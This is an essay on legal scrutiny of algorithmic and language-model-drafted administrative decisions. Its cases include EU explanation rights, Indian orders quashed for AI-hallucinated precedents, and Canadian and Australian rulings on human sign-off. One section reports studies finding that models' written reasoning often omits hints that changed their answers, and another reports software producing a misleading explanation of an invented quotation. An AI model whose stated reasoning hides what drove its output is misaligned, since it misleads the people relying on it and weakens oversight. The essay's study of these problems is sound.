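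The court then applied this standard to the programme's main forecast. The government expected nitrogen deposits to fall from 1,830 to 1,445 moles per hectare a year between 2012 and 2030. Existing policies accounted for more than 300 of that 385-mole drop. The group pointed out that the measured concentration of ammonia, a nitrogen compound, had not fallen since 2000. The provincial authority replied that the calculation allowed for this, but the documents did not show how. The court therefore held that the forecast was not transparent enough. As in the American case about power stations, an outsider found a weakness without the code, by comparing a prediction with measurements.

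General publication suits a tool that affects thousands of people. By the end of 2016, applicants had sought 4,299 permits under the programme, and it would make little sense for each objector to litigate separately over the same assumptions. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that legal writers had overlooked this part of the ruling. The ruling was an interim judgment, however, and also referred questions about nature protection to the EU's Court of Justice. The duty to publish may achieve less with a trained model, because even its developers may not understand the patterns it learned.

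The four cases concern different kinds of access, each of which can leave some errors hidden:

| What the person can examine | Error they could find | Error they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Their own data, as in *Loomis* | A wrong number of arrests | Too much weight on arrests |
| Choices, data and assumptions, as with AERIUS | A forecast that conflicts with measurements | A mistake in the code |
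| A working copy, as in *Eisai* | A result that depends on one weak assumption | False source data |
| All the code and data, as the Houston teachers wanted | A miscalculated score | A correct calculation of the wrong thing |

### When the score is itself the decision

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the solely automated decisions that Article 22 restricts. If one company calculates a score and another acts on it, the first can try to escape the duty to provide this information by saying that it decided nothing, and the second by saying that its staff made the decision.

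The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *SCHUFA* (2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose the factors or their weights. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. Otherwise the agency would owe the woman no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it would not know how the score worked.

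The national court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. A score that an official weighs against much other evidence might not meet the test. *SCHUFA* concerned a private contract, but its reasoning seems to apply to a public authority that buys a score and nearly always follows it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what the affected person is owed. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, the company behind the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The Austrian court had good reason to suspect that the refusal was based on a different profile.

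An expert appointed by that court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after the customer's, so that she could check what it disclosed.

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which data the company used, and the complexity of the system is no excuse for failing to explain it. However, neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation of how far different personal data would have changed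 the result. If Dun & Bradstreet had used a profile that differed from what it told the customer, it would have to explain why.

This right helps people understand a decision more than it helps them check the explanation. A company could give the customer a clear and plausible account of a calculation it never performed. The Court addressed this by requiring a company that claims the information contains trade secrets or other people's data to give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The right protects individuals but not companies, and EU or national law can restrict it where necessary and proportionate.

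### Explanation rights in French law and the EU AI Act

French law goes further for decisions by public bodies. Under a 2016 law, an authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so in the decision. If the person asks, it must then explain, in an intelligible form, how and to what extent the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and where they came from, the parameters and any weights applied to the person's case, and the operations the program carried out. The duty also applies when software played only a part in the decision, so the authority cannot avoid it by having an official sign the result.

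There are exceptions, including one for information that would hamper the detection of offences. But in 2018 France's Constitutional Council held that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm whose principles it cannot disclose without revealing protected secrets. It also barred authorities from basing decisions solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and validation.

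Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that are based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act and that have legal or similarly significant effects the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

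Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on the listed high-risk systems, possibly until December 2027. Those rules include the one that classifies systems as high-risk, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. Anyone who wants to rely on Article 86 before December 2027 needs to check when both it and the classification rule apply under the amended timetable.

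Many regulators' tools may fall outside Article 86. The Act's list covers systems that decide eligibility for public benefits or assess people's creditworthiness, but the creditworthiness category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The Act's preamble also says systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement tools. A European trader penalised with the help of a market regulator's score might therefore have to rely on the ordinary duty to give reasons and the right to see the file.

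### Trade secrets and disclosure to a tribunal or expert

Suppliers have a legitimate interest in secrecy, because a competitor who learned the method could copy it without paying for the research. If disclosure were compulsory, some suppliers would probably refuse to sell to public authorities. The aftermath of the Houston case, as the union describes it, suggests that this risk is real.

Sometimes the authority has promised to keep a model or its data confidential. In *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (The National Archives), another challenge by a drug company, NICE said it would have liked to release its economic model but had promised confidentiality to the owner of essential data. *A model consultation* (Dedman and Brasted, 2009) treats this case and *Eisai* together as guidance on balancing confidentiality against disclosure. An authority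 can avoid much of the problem by negotiating a right to disclose before it buys a model or accepts the data.

Where a secret already exists, a court can inspect the material privately. *Dun & Bradstreet* requires the authority or court to weigh the interests in each case before deciding whether to release all, some or none of the material. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian law that normally refused access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. Private inspection protects the supplier, but it excludes the person most motivated to find a mistake, who often knows the facts best. It also depends on the judge being able to understand the model, which *Loomis* gives reason to doubt.

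An independent expert can help with the second problem, and disclosure to a small group with a duty of confidentiality can help with both. The EU's trade-secrets directive provides for such groups in lawsuits about the theft or misuse of secrets. Each group must include the parties' lawyers and at least one individual from each party. A tribunal hearing an appeal against a penalty could use a similar arrangement if its rules allowed it. The trader's expert would need the data and a working copy as well as the code, since partial access was not enough for the expert in Houston.

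If the supplier still refuses, the authority can stop using the score. The Texas court said teachers had no constitutional right to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets, but the district could not use those secrets to justify violating the teachers' rights. The proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. French law imposes essentially the same choice. This seems fair, because it was the authority that chose the supplier.

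### Gaming, privacy and unreadable disclosure

Regulators also worry that disclosure will help people evade the model. That risk depends on what the model measures, and is greatest when the model relies on a sign that offenders can easily remove while still committing the offence. People cannot change how many times they have already been arrested, and if the model measures the prohibited conduct itself, avoiding a flag may simply mean obeying the law.

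There is a reasonable case for keeping some selection rules secret while the regulator is still looking for suspects, because publishing the triggers of a live surveillance system helps every future manipulator. That case is much weaker once the regulator wants to use a score to prove someone's guilt, because the accused then has to answer it, and giving one trader the details helps far fewer people. Traders and their lawyers could still pass on what they learn, so a tribunal might let only an expert see the details.

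Other people's privacy is harder to protect when a score depends on comparisons. The Houston teachers needed the results of other teachers' pupils, and the Austrian expert wanted a year of other people's credit scores. A trader might similarly need the trading records of the accounts the model compared with theirs. Removing names would help, although someone who knows the market might still recognise a large trader from the dates and amounts. An expert could instead rerun the calculation on the full data and report only whether the score was correct.

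An authority that relies on a score should give the trader a plain explanation and provide material that the trader's expert can test. Critics also object that disclosure is useless if the recipient cannot read it. Most traders would learn nothing from thousands of lines of code, and the Court of Justice was right that a formula is not an explanation. But an expert needs the technical detail to verify the score.

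Not everyone can afford an expert to test a model. Eisai was a drug company, the Houston teachers had a union with more than 6,100 members, and an organised group brought the Dutch challenge. But a trader facing a fine of 500,000 rupees may find that testing the model costs more than the fine.

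## What happens when a language model writes the reasons?

A risk score comes without reasons, so an officer who relies on one still has to write the order. A language model can also write it, producing within a minute or so pages that set out the facts, state the law, cite precedents and reject the trader's arguments one by one. The result may look like a well-reasoned order even if nobody has thought the case through.

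*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) describes a plan by the US state of Nevada to have a Google system draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would review each draft, and the state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

Reasons drafted by a language model still commit the authority and give the losing party something to challenge on appeal. But an official who only reads the draft misses the discipline of writing out the reasons, which the Franks Committee valued.

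### How a language model invents a precedent

An Indian citation such as "(2019) 16 SCC 528" gives the year, volume and first page of a judgment in the series Supreme Court Cases. A model's training text contains huge numbers of these citations, next to party names and summaries of what the court held. When an officer asks for a precedent on a bank guarantee, the model builds a citation one likely piece at a time: a bank as the first party, then a company, a recent year and a volume number in the right range. Each piece is plausible, but the process doesn't ensure that together they match a real judgment. Mondaq's *AI-Hallucinated Precedents And The Integrity Of Adjudication In India* adds that a model can also merge several decisions or credit a genuine rule to the wrong case.

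Some tools search a law database first and pass the results to the model. This should make invented cases rarer, but the model can still misdescribe a judgment that the search found.

Some hallucinated citations are harder to spot than others. In February 2026 a bench led by India's Chief Justice complained about petitions citing non-existent judgments, including one called "Mercy vs Mankind", according to Hindustan Times. A quick search exposes an invented case. An invented paragraph in a genuine judgment takes longer to find, because the citation leads to a real case. The Delhi High Court faced this in September 2025, and Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* describes it as more insidious than a made-up case. If the judgment and the passage both exist but do not support the point, the reader has to understand the judgment to notice the error.

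### Why a model's stated reasoning can be misleading

Even if every citation is genuine, the reasons a model writes may not describe what produced its conclusion. When an officer asks a model why it recommended a penalty, the model writes a new explanation rather than retrieving a record of the calculation behind the recommendation.

Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer. Because the answer builds on that text, the text is better evidence of how the model reached it than an explanation written afterwards, but it can still leave out things that mattered. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint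 25% of the time on average. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an officer should not treat length as a sign that an explanation is complete.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a similar problem without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was bigger or earlier than another, then asked again with the two swapped. Sometimes a model answered yes both times, or no both times, and gave a plausible argument for each answer. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 13% of the pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned before answering, did so on only 0.04%.

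These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers used quiz questions instead of case files, so the percentages may not apply to an order drafted today. A different test gave a more favourable result. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the research organisation METR (2025) used hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, and the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used the hint.

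Machine-written reasoning is therefore probably more trustworthy for a long calculation, such as a trader's profit across hundreds of trades, than for a choice that a small influence can change. For example, if an officer's prompt includes a high risk score, the model could choose the larger of two defensible penalties and write a paragraph that attributes the penalty entirely to the trader's conduct.

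Asking the software to explain an error can make matters worse. A footnote in the Supreme Court of India's judgment in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026) describes an English case in which a junior lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons accepted an invented quotation from a statute. When the High Court questioned the quotation, the firm sent a misleading explanation that the software had also produced.

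### Six precedents in an insolvency case

The Indian judgment arose from a loan of two billion rupees that Jammu and Kashmir Bank made to Pan India Utilities in 2013. Essel Infraprojects, a company in the same group as the borrower, guaranteed repayment. After Pan India defaulted, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal, which handles corporate insolvency, to open proceedings against Essel over a debt of 874 million rupees. Essel argued that two reorganisations approved by the Bombay High Court in 2014 had moved its liability to another company. It also pointed out that the bank's 2017 renewal letter did not mention the guarantee.

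The tribunal ruled for the bank in August 2024 and relied on six precedents. The Supreme Court later checked each of them:

| Precedent as the tribunal cited it | What the Supreme Court found |
|---|---|
| State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure | The citation belongs to a different case, and the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India | Correct citation, non-existent paragraph |
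| ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate | Non-existent citation |
| V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications | Non-existent citation |
| Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty | Correct citation, non-existent paragraph |
| Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India | Non-existent citation |

Four of the six names include a bank, which suits a dispute about a bank guarantee.

Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, appealed, and the appellate tribunal dismissed the appeal in September 2025. It had a genuine ground, a clause in the guarantee deed under which no merger would affect the guarantee. But it also listed all six precedents in its decision without noticing that anything was wrong with them.

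Singh's counsel told the Supreme Court that the precedents were fake and probably AI-generated. The bank did not defend them, and stated in an affidavit that its lawyers had never cited them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The judges remarked that courts and tribunals implicitly trust lawyers who cite precedents, but that does not explain the failure here, because on the bank's account no lawyer had cited these. The appellate tribunal presumably trusted the tribunal below in the same way.

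On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court set aside both decisions and sent the case back to the tribunal, asking it to decide afresh, preferably within two weeks. It expressed no view on whether Essel owed the money. It called the precedents AI-generated but made no finding about who had used which program.

The fresh decision took more than seven weeks. In the National Company Law Tribunal's *Jammu And Kashmir Bank Limited Vs Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2026), two new members treated Essel's liability under the guarantee deed as the only remaining issue and quoted the deed at length. Insolvency Tracker's *NCLT go-ahead to insolvency process against Subhash Chandra firm Essel Infraprojects* reports that they ruled for the bank again.

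### A diamond penalty, a tax registration and a consent order

After the Essel case, which began in a tribunal, the next order to reach the Supreme Court came from a customs officer. In October 2025 the Additional Commissioner of Customs in Surat fined Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya about 4.25 billion rupees (425 crore) after finding that he had declared natural diamonds as laboratory-grown to pay a lower tariff. The Gujarat High Court dismissed his appeal in January 2026.

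Gadiya told the Supreme Court that AI had generated several of the judgments and articles in the penalty order. Datta (2026) recounts in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* that the judges checked the material themselves. Some of the cases did not exist or had fake citations, and some real ones did not support what the officer had cited them for. The government's lawyer did not contest this. On 2 September the Court set aside both the penalty and the High Court's order, and required a different officer of the same rank to decide the case again. It left any disciplinary action to the original officer's superiors.

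As Mint (2026) emphasises, the Court did not decide whether Gadiya had misdeclared the diamonds. It also did not list the fake authorities or explain which of the officer's conclusions had depended on them. The Court's order leaves unclear whether anyone had raised the problem in the High Court. But in both Supreme Court cases, an appellate body had upheld an order containing fake authorities before anyone acted on the fault.

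Something similar seems to have happened to Faiz Enterprise, a firm in Gujarat. The state cancelled its goods and services tax registration in December 2025. A State Tax Officer had cited three judgments. According to *Gujarat HC Quashes GST Orders Over AI-Cited Non-Existent Judgments* (Kanoi, 2026), one did not exist, and the other two were irrelevant and had the wrong citations. An appeal within the tax department ended in May 2026, evidently without helping the firm, which then went to the Gujarat High Court.

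The officer admitted using AI to draft the order and apologised. He said he was on probation and inexperienced, and had since attended training on using AI. The state tax department issued instructions on 18 August, and two days later the High Court warned that breaching them would be contempt of court. Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (2026) reports that officers must check every authority against official sources, find the original paragraph behind any AI paraphrase, and apply their own minds to the facts and law. The state offered to start again with a new show-cause notice, so the High Court set the order aside without deciding whether the firm should keep its registration.

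What went wrong is least clear in the Bombay case. On 11 August 2026, the Commissioner of Customs made an order against Quanta Logistics, citing two Supreme Court judgments that the company could not find in any database. The company asked for copies in September but did not receive them. Joshi (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* that the company relied on *Gadiya* in court and that the department agreed to reconsider. The High Court quashed the order by consent on 30 October.

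Consent meant the judges did not have to settle the facts. Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* (2026) notes that the court did not record checking the citations and the department did not admit using AI. The case went back to the Commissioner's office, which had eight weeks from 5 November to finish. The same person may decide it again.

Of these four cases, only *Faiz* includes an admission that somebody used AI. The source may not matter much to the affected person, because an invented precedent is false whether AI or a human made it up. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court set aside an income-tax commissioner's appeal order, which had itself introduced citations to six non-existent cases. The commissioner, who had since retired, said that an inspector had supplied the citations and that he had inserted them unchecked because of a heavy workload. According to The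 Indian Express's *Delhi High Court flags use of ‘hallucinated’, AI-generated rulings* (2026), the judges wanted strict action whether such citations came from AI or were "self-generated".

### Should an "iota" of fake material void an order?

In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Supreme Court of India ruled that a decision relying on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the material had a direct or an indirect bearing on it. Courts must set the decision aside if even "an iota" of such material entered the decision-making. The Court applied this rule strictly, without considering whether the clause in the guarantee deed was enough to support the result.

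The Andhra Pradesh High Court had taken the opposite view in January 2026. A trial judge had rejected objections to a report by an advocate-commissioner, a lawyer whom a court appoints to inspect something and report back. The High Court knew that the judge had cited non-existent cases, but it upheld the decision because the judge had applied settled principles about the weight of such reports. Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound* adds that the parties could still challenge the report at trial, so the ruling had not decided the suit.

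The Supreme Court of India took up the case the following month in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Another Versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Another* (2026). The same two judges who later decided *Pooja Ramesh Singh* wrote that they were concerned with the process of adjudication, not the decision on the merits. They considered reliance on fake judgments misconduct rather than an ordinary error.

There are good arguments for the strict rule. Anyone who looks up a fake citation in the law report will discover that it is fake, so a fake in the decision shows that the officer did not check. An officer who skipped that check may also not have read the trader's 40-page reply, which is harder for anyone else to verify. The fake citation is therefore evidence of a careless decision, and it matters even if the legal proposition is right.

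The strict rule also fits the principle in *Gill* that courts judge an order by its stated reasons. A higher court that replaces a fake precedent with a genuine one supplies a reason the officer never gave. The rule is also easy to apply, and complying with it takes little effort because checking a citation takes minutes.

Even so, the outcome of the Essel case counts against it. The second decision came about two years after the first and reached the same result. The delay hurt the bank, which had not supplied the fake precedents. Essel did get a decision it could test against real law and the words of the deed, but an appellate body able to rehear the case could have provided that without sending the case back.

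The rule could also reward misconduct. Suppose a trader's lawyer cites an invented case on a minor point, the officer accepts it, and the trader loses on everything else. Read literally, the rule would let the trader escape the order. The Supreme Court asked the Bar Council to discipline lawyers who cite fake cases, but did not say what should happen to the decision in this situation. It also acknowledged that verifying every cited precedent would be a hardship for courts, but its rule leaves them little choice but to do so.

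The phrase "no decision" is hard to take literally. If the order never existed in law, a trader could perhaps ignore it without appealing, and anyone who had acted on it would be legally exposed. The Court itself took the usual steps of setting the decisions aside and telling the parties to preserve the current position until the tribunal ruled again.

The Court also confined its judgment to hallucinated material that someone presents or relies on "as if it were a court precedent". The rule does not clearly cover an invented witness statement, which could do a trader far more harm than an unnecessary citation. The trader would have to use the older ground that the officer made a finding without evidence.

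A rule that counted only errors that mattered would avoid these problems. In English planning law, challengers already have to show that a gap in the reasons caused them substantial prejudice. But it would be unfair to make a trader prove what an officer would have decided without the fake precedent, since only the officer could know. The authority should have to show that other reasons already in the order are enough to support the result. The Delhi High Court perhaps took a similar position. It accepted that an authority may rely on its own reasoning without citing any precedent, but held that an order founded on incorrect law cannot stand.

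The strict rule is easiest to defend when a regulator penalises someone, because the authority that made the mistake then bears most of the burden of starting again. It is harder to defend in a dispute between two private parties, like the one between the bank and Essel, where a winner who did nothing wrong has to wait.

### Which errors come to light

The Indian cases are not a representative sample of what goes wrong when language models write reasons. Quanta could test the Commissioner's order because, as Contestability observes, Supreme Court judgments are public, so the company needed no access to anything inside the customs department. It is much harder to detect an error in how an officer, or a model, weighed the evidence:

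| Defect in the order | What the losing party needs in order to find it |
|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A search of a law database |
| Invented paragraph in a real case | The text of the judgment |
| Real case that does not support the point | The judgment and enough legal knowledge to follow it |
| Invented quotation from a witness | The transcript of the hearing |
| Argument left out | The party's own written reply |
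| Evidence given the wrong weight | The whole record, and a reviewer willing to weigh it again |

The last defect may be hard to detect. An order might accept one witness's account over another's because the first witness was "consistent and credible". That could be a fair assessment, or the model could have written the phrase because it usually appears in orders where the authority wins. The losing party can dispute the assessment but has no source to look up to check it.

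Courts see a skewed sample of errors, mainly the ones that are easy to find. Suppose that officers issue 1,000 machine-drafted orders, of which 50 contain a fake citation and another 100 misjudge the evidence. If the losing parties expose 80% of the fake citations but only 10% of the misjudgments, courts will set aside 40 orders for fake citations and ten for misjudged evidence. Anyone who counted court rulings would conclude that fake citations made up four-fifths of the errors, when they made up a third.

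Now suppose every office buys a program that checks citations, and the fake ones disappear. The number of orders set aside falls from 50 to 10, while the number of faulty orders falls only from 150 to 100. Officials could easily take the first figure as proof that they had solved the problem. The Gujarat instructions could have a similar effect, because a court can enforce the duty to verify citations by checking the law reports but has no comparable way to enforce the duty to think independently.

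Courts' deference to findings of fact adds to the imbalance. Pasquale relays experts' warning that under the Nevada plan, a mistake the referee carelessly approved might be impossible to overturn, because a court there cannot substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's.

Some factual errors are easy to spot. Staff of two US federal judges used AI to draft orders that attributed fake quotations to defendants and named people who had no part in the case. The parties could recognise these mistakes at once because they knew who was involved and what they had said.

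The original Essel order contains other signs of trouble that are not mentioned in the Supreme Court's judgment. *Jammu and Kashmir Bank Limited V/s Essel Infraprojects Limited* (Sinha, 2024) states, under the heading for the bank's submissions, that Essel's objections to a demand notice "are rejected", as if the tribunal had already ruled. The summary of Essel's reply includes the words "we clearly demonstrated", apparently copied from Essel's own papers. The order mixes the parties' arguments with the tribunal's own voice, but a reader cannot tell whether a person or a program did this, or whether anyone weighed those arguments before ruling against Essel.

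To learn how often machine-drafted orders misjudge the evidence, somebody would have to pick a random sample of them, including orders nobody appealed, and decide each case again from the record.

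## Does human sign-off make the decision the officer's own?

An officer can sign an order without having decided anything. Software makes this easier, because the draft may already contain a finding, a penalty and several pages of reasons. Courts faced the same problem long before computers, when the official with the power to decide had left the decision to a superior, a subordinate or a fixed policy. They developed rules on delegation, hearing and discretion, which also bear on an officer who relies on a program.

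### Delegation, hearing and discretion

Under the rule against delegation, a person given a power by a legislature may not hand it to somebody else. According to a Canadian lawyer's comment on Mondaq, the rule covers decisions that need judgment, such as rulings on people's rights, but not clerical work. A statute can permit delegation, expressly or by implication, as long as there are criteria to guide the delegate. In Britain, civil servants may usually decide in their minister's name, but some powers are personal. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's 1970s convictions for trying to escape from detention, because a junior minister had made the detention order and the law required the Secretary of State to consider it personally.

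The person who decides a case must also hear it. In the 1950s, private bus operators in Andhra Pradesh objected to a state takeover of their routes. A departmental secretary heard their objections, but the Chief Minister made the decision. The Supreme Court of India struck it down because a hearing before one person is "an empty formality" if another decides. The decision-maker does not always have to attend the hearing, but must consider the evidence and arguments.

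Finally, officials cannot lawfully surrender their discretion. In 1951 the Supreme Court of India held that the cancellation of a cinema permit was not the decision of Bombay's police commissioner, because he had only passed on an instruction from the state government. Officials can also surrender their discretion by never departing from a policy. The House of Lords held in *British Oxygen* (1970) that a ministry could normally refuse grants for equipment costing less than £25 an item, but had to listen to anyone with something new to say.

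Suppose a SEBI officer uses a program that summarises a trader's reply and recommends a penalty of 800,000 rupees. If the officer reads only the summary and it leaves out the trader's main argument, the officer has not really heard the trader. If the officer adopts every figure the program produces, the program sets the penalties in practice, whatever the statute provides. Using the figure as a starting point is probably lawful. But if the trader points out that she reported the breach herself, and the officer replies that the program has no field for that, the officer has treated the recommendation as a fixed rule.

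### An arbitrator's fictitious authorities

The Quebec Superior Court applied the delegation rule to AI in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Osman, a company providing residential care in Montreal, claimed about C$1.2 million from the health authority for a period when it had beds available but was not paid. The authority refused to pay in 2021. Under the parties' agreement, Osman or its association had 90 days to give written notice of a dispute, but the association did so almost three years later. In August 2025 an arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

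Quebec judges may not reconsider the merits of an arbitral award. Even a legally tenuous award stands unless it has one of a short list of defects, such as the arbitrator's failure to follow the agreed procedure. Osman and the association argued that the arbitrator had breached that procedure by delegating part of the decision to generative AI.

The arbitrator had relied on a scholarly article that nobody could find, and on three court decisions and an arbitral award that did not exist. The three court citations led to unrelated cases. Justice Sheehan found that these were the only authorities supporting the arbitrator's own reasoning, since the others appeared in summaries of the parties' arguments. The health authority objected that no expert had shown that the arbitrator used AI. Sheehan replied that the civil standard of proof was enough, and concluded that the arbitrator had delegated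 his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". He set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

Sheehan's reasoning depends on the idea that writing reasons is part of deciding. He quoted an earlier judgment in which Quebec's Court of Appeal observed that people often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. He also relied on the parties' right to the arbitrator they had chosen, the secrecy of an arbitrator's deliberations and public confidence in arbitration. An arbitrator may still use clerks, research assistants and translators, provided that the arbitrator remains responsible for the drafting.

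The finding that the arbitrator had delegated his decision was only one possible inference. The fictitious authorities show that he did not check them, but not whether he or the program decided that the claim was late. He had heard the parties for half a day, and might have made up his mind before asking a program for supporting law. His conclusion was defensible, because the Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract. But if decision-makers test their first impressions by writing out their reasons, an arbitrator who has a program write the legal reasoning and does not check it has skipped that test, even if the first impression was his own.

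Sheehan was less strict than the Indian judges who would set aside an order over an "iota" of hallucinated precedent. He wrote that not every award with a wrong citation, or with some AI drafting, should be set aside, and that a court should consider how serious the breach was and how much it affected the award. He also left open the possibility of a court upholding a correct or reasonable decision on appeal or judicial review despite the breach. A regulator's order normally reaches a court by one of those routes, so the ruling is less of a threat to regulators than it first appears.

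Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, notes another of Sheehan's concerns, that rigid programmed logic is inconsistent with discretion. This concern fits a formula that always produces the same penalty from the same inputs. It fits a language model less well, because the same request can produce different answers. With a language model, the greater risk is that the officer stops exercising discretion because the draft looks finished.

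### A tax letter that was not a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, the tax office argued that its own officer had not made a decision. Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the tax office to cancel. After talking to both men, an officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter offered to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as a "payout figure" that included interest. The officer had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got there.

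Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest. He argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not decide again.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with Pintarich about the natural meaning of the letter, but he still lost. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much interest and had reached no conclusion about it, so the letter did not amount to a decision.

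Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that letting officials disown an apparent decision by pointing to their private thoughts would undermine administrative law. If the officer had dictated the letter and signed a mistyped version without checking it, nobody would doubt that he had made a decision. Kerr would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practice, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He also warned that requiring a mental process might soon be out of date. Australian law already treated some computer decisions as an agency's own, for example in the registration of business names.

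The majority's test protected the authority in this case and left a taxpayer with a debt he had reason to think he had settled, even though the test sounds like a safeguard against automation. The same test could help a trader if an officer signs a machine-written penalty order without reading it or considering the case. There would be no mental process behind the order, so arguably there would be no decision to enforce. But the trader would have much more trouble proving that. The tax office won because its own officer testified about what he had not considered, and an officer whose regulator wants to keep a penalty has no reason to volunteer such evidence.

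Kerr's test has a drawback too, because an outsider would understand any signed order as a decision, whether or not the officer had thought about it. His test prevents an authority from disowning what it has sent out, while the majority's test requires a person to have reached a conclusion. These aims conflict only if one definition of "decision" has to serve both. A court could hold an authority to a letter that favours a citizen and still set aside a penalty that no official had considered.

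### A visa officer's spreadsheet

The Federal Court of Canada's *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023) concerned an Iranian entrepreneur who wanted a work permit to start a lift and escalator business. A visa officer refused because he was not satisfied that the applicant would leave Canada at the end of his stay. In his notes, the officer criticised the business plan in detail. The plan predicted first-year profits of more than $540,000 without evidence of clients, and budgeted for an office but not a warehouse. The officer did not explain in the notes what these weaknesses had to do with whether the applicant would leave.

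Haghshenas argued that the refusal was based on artificial intelligence, namely the immigration department's Chinook software. Justice Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but found that an officer had made the decision. The court therefore had to decide only whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". Brown found the procedure fair and the decision reasonable, and dismissed the application.

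The ruling is weak authority on AI, because Chinook might not use any. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools* points out that nobody briefed the court on how the software worked, and that the government did not rebut the applicant's account of it. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) describes Chinook as a Microsoft Excel-based tool that displays case information on one screen and contains no decision-making algorithm. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) adds that using it does not make an officer's review any less thorough.

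When the health authority relied on *Haghshenas* in the Osman case, the Quebec Superior Court distinguished it because the evidence in *Haghshenas* showed that the officer had made the decision. Sheehan and Brown could therefore both be right about the facts before them, but they still disagree about how much the process matters. For Brown, a reasonable result was enough once a person had decided. Sheehan cancelled an award because of how it was made, although he had no power to review whether its result was reasonable. Much of this difference comes from their powers. A judge reviewing an arbitral award may examine little except the process, while a judge reviewing a visa refusal starts with the officer's reasons.

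| Case | What the software did | Evidence of the person's thinking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ARIHQ* | Wrote legal reasoning, as the judge inferred | Fictitious authorities that the arbitrator had not checked | Award set aside |
| *Pintarich* | Produced a letter from a template | The officer's testimony that he had not decided | No decision existed |
| *Haghshenas* | Assembled information for the officer | Notes about the particular business plan | Refusal upheld |

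### Why a rubber stamp is hard to prove

Courts presume that officials have done their duty properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In *Haghshenas*, Justice Brown treated the officer as having considered all the evidence, including material the notes did not mention. A losing party who suspects that the officer only clicked "approve" has to rebut that presumption, usually without access to the officer.

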